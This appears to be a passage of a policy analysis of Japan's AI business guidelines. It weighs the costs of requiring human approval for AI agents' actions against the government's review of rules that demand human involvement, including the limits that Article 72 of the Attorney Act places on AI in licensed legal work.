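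The case for human judgment is strongest where the company saves the time and someone else bears the loss. Suppose an insurer's agent wrongly delays a pensioner's claim. The insurer keeps the hours it saved, while the pensioner has to notice the mistake, find out that software made it, and complain. An insurer that counts only its own costs will therefore use too little human judgment, even if it calculates honestly. The ministries could meet both demands by shortening the list of risks and putting harm to people outside the company near the top.

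### Large companies, small firms and town halls

SoftBank uses the guidelines extensively within the company and gives them to customers as a common reference. Urano, who represents SoftBank on the panel, said its top executives had told all employees to use AI as much as they could, and that the company collects business ideas every month and rewards staff for them. This shows that a company can follow the guidelines while strongly encouraging staff to use AI, but not that the guidelines helped.

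LY Corporation, which runs the LINE messaging app and Yahoo Japan, consults the guidelines when it turns abstract policies into internal rules, 日本時事新聞 reports. It described them as unique in Japan because they also cover business ethics. But LY set up its AI ethics department in October 2023, six months before Version 1.0, so the guidelines saved some work for staff it already had.

A small firm has no such department. The main part and the appendix come to more than 230 pages, which take nearly eight hours to read at two minutes a page. A company with 30 employees needs as long to read them as one with 30,000, and then has to work out which parts apply to it. The ministries wrote the handbook partly because the text is so long. But they have proposed a long list of tasks for business users in the next version, which could add to the burden.

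Sudo told the panel that many local governments read the guidelines closely because they have to explain their AI projects to their assemblies. Staff who are introducing AI want more examples and more detail, especially on system design and security. A shorter text would help the parts maker but not these officials, so Sudo suggested separating simple advice from detailed advice. Experts also asked for financial support for municipalities' AI costs at the first meeting of the government's AI and Digital Reform Council in October, according to 日本時事新聞.

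Officials can learn about such burdens only if they give people time to describe them. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation, complained in June that it had less than a week to comment on the draft Basic Plan and asked for about a month. It had made the same complaint about the Article 13 guideline.

### Reading time and waiting time

The cost of approval depends on the task. At ¥1,500 an hour, reading the parts maker's 12 weekly steel orders costs ¥600 a week, or about ¥31,000 a year, and one wrong delivery of steel could easily cost more than that.

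Waiting for a person to become available can delay an order more than the review itself. If a factory's agent proposes a steel order at six on Friday evening and the office manager returns at nine on Monday, a two-minute decision takes 63 hours. That hardly matters if the factory needs the steel in two weeks, but a similar delay would make an agent useless for buying electricity at prices that change every half-hour. A price limit set in advance would work better for electricity. The guidance would cause serious delay mainly if companies read "human judgment" as requiring a person to approve every action.

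The guidance also has little bearing on uses where the AI doesn't act. Nakagawa told the panel that Japanese companies tend to use AI for safety and efficiency, while American and German ones also use it to come up with new business ideas. Nakagawa was repeating what others had said, not presenting data. If the claim is true, advice on approval requests can't explain much of the difference, since an AI doesn't need approval to suggest an idea.

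### More than 16,000 laws and rules

On 5 December, Ziegler (2026) reported in *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz* that the government wants to review more than 16,000 laws, regulations and other rules to widen the use of AI. Not all of these rules necessarily obstruct AI.

Government documents describe such an effort but don't give the number. On 29 June, Prime Minister Takaichi announced a fundamental review across ministries, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Takaichi wanted to attract private investment by making rules more predictable for companies, and said, for example, that restrictions on testing walking robots on pavements prevent investment. The government then turned an existing reform council into the AI and Digital Reform Council and moved its secretariat to the Digital Agency, the Prime Minister's Office reported in July.

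At the new council's first meeting, Chief Cabinet Secretary Kihara asked ministers to aim for a "best mix" of AI and people, to write principles for the reform by the end of the year, and to recheck what officials call analogue rules (Prime Minister's Office). These rules require a particular manual method, such as inspecting something by eye or keeping a person on site. The government also invited companies to name, by 30 October, rules that hinder the use of AI, according to 日本時事新聞. The companies' answers could be better evidence of delay than anything the review panel has heard.

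Officials have published one useful measurement, from a city that checks the area planted with crops. The work used to take about 300 people and 2,100 hours. With satellite images and AI, it took about 40 people and 320 hours, 日本時事新聞 reports. The 1,780 hours saved are worth about ¥2.7 million at ¥1,500 an hour, before the cost of the images and software. But the city changed how it gathers facts, so the figures don't show what it would save by letting an agent decide what to do about a farmer whose field doesn't match the records.

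### Work that only qualified people may do

Japanese law reserves many tasks for people who meet certain conditions, such as lawyers and tax accountants. The expert panel that discussed the ¥50,000 earphones on 24 November is also working on these restrictions. Its officials sorted the reserved tasks into seven kinds: writing documents, making judgments, certifying and auditing, advising, representing or mediating, managing and supervising, and physical work. They think software could assist with or take over the first five. The last two also need cameras, robots or other equipment. But the officials reject "easy" replacement, because the rules protect things like people's lives, property and trust in public institutions.

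Under their preliminary scheme, the same AI can be acceptable or not depending on who uses it:

| Type of AI | A qualified person uses it | The general public uses it |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | Usually no problem, and welcome as an aid | May break the law if it in effect does the reserved work |
| Specialised in reserved work | Usually no problem, and welcome as an aid | Likely to break the law if replacing the professional is its core function |
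| For work on site | Officials may relax rules on a person's presence; robots must be safe | Probably few cases so far |

A provider can't always avoid legal responsibility by having the customer trigger the action, because the law may treat what the customer does with the service as the provider's own act, depending on how the service is designed.

The clearest precedent is the Ministry of Justice's guideline of 21 August on Article 72 of the Attorney Act, which bars people who aren't lawyers from handling legal cases for payment. For services aimed at businesses, the ministry applies the restriction to disputes that have broken out or are almost unavoidable. Reviewing an ordinary contract is generally allowed if the service isn't designed for disputes, has no special features for them and includes safeguards against misuse. Drafting a court complaint or a settlement agreement is generally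 restricted.

The parts maker's agent could therefore check a new steel contract, but a service that drafts a settlement with a supplier who delivered the wrong steel would risk breaking Article 72 of the Attorney Act. Version 1.2 recommends involving a person, but the office manager's approval wouldn't help here because the office manager isn't a lawyer. The penalty is up to two years in prison or a fine of up to ¥3 million, so Article 72 is far more likely than the guidelines to keep a product off the market.

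Clearer limits would help companies more than a shorter list of risks. The Japan Innovation Party asked in October for similar guidelines for tax accountants, patent attorneys and other professions by the end of the year. The Regulatory Reform Council has also taken up AI in licensed work and plans to report around May 2027, according to 日本時事新聞's *規制改革推進会議、5WGで審議開始 AIの士業活用や自動運転、答申は27年5月めど* (2026). The guidelines for business may even help open licensed work to AI. Ochiai told the review panel in February that talks with the Ministry of Justice about the Attorney Act might refer to them.

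### Do the two policies clash?

The guidance and the government's review of existing rules mostly divide decisions between people and AI. Many of the rules under review require a person's presence or labour, while the guidance is about a person's judgment. For example, a licensed broker must still attend when an AI reads out the legally required explanation of a property to a buyer, and officials want to clarify when this is unnecessary. Health screening comes closer to the guidance's concern with judgment, because at least two doctors must read each image. The government is considering whether one could be enough with AI, which would halve the required number of doctors but still have a doctor judge every image.

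The Digital Agency divides the work in a similar way. On 30 October it began a trial of a tool that searches past answers to parliamentary questions and drafts new ones. Officials still finalise the answers and make the policy decisions, according to News On Japan's *Japan Introduces AI to Reduce Civil Servants' Workloads*. The agency expects to save time even though a person has to handle every answer, but the article includes no measurement of the time saved.

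The governing Liberal Democratic Party (自由民主党, 2026) describes this approach in *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* as a shift from asking what AI can do to asking what only humans can do. The Basic Plan gives a partial answer, that people should keep responsibility for decisions. In a footnote, it lists three ideas still under discussion:

- *Human in the loop*: people take a direct part while the AI carries out a task.
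- *Human on the loop*: people design and monitor the process, and the AI carries it out.
- *Human in the lead*: people use AI as a tool and keep the initiative in decisions.

Only the first comes close to an approval request. A company could let its agent place small orders on its own and still follow the plan, as long as someone had set the limits and took responsibility for the results.

The government also plans to loosen some rules by opening licensed work to AI, according to inews24, a South Korean news site that cites the Yomiuri Shimbun. At the same time, it is preparing the binding duties in the November outline, but these duties wouldn't make an ordinary company add approval requests.

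The guidance on agents conflicts with the draft reform principles of 24 November when AI becomes as good as the person who checks it. Under those principles, organisations should generally use a technology once it has proved at least as accurate and safe as people. Officials also want to find rules that unreasonably require human involvement. The guidance isn't a legal rule, but the Basic Plan includes guidelines in the review, so someone could argue that the advice on human judgment should also be removed.

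A lower error rate wouldn't be enough to justify letting the agent place every order without approval. Suppose the office manager gets three orders in 1,000 wrong, losing ¥20,000 on each, and the agent gets only one wrong but loses ¥500,000 on it. The agent makes a third as many mistakes but loses more than eight times as much money. The company could let it place small orders alone and keep approval for large ones, which would satisfy both policies. The draft principles also call for letting users know when AI is involved and ask for a human where necessary, which is close to what Kimura and Kondo wanted.
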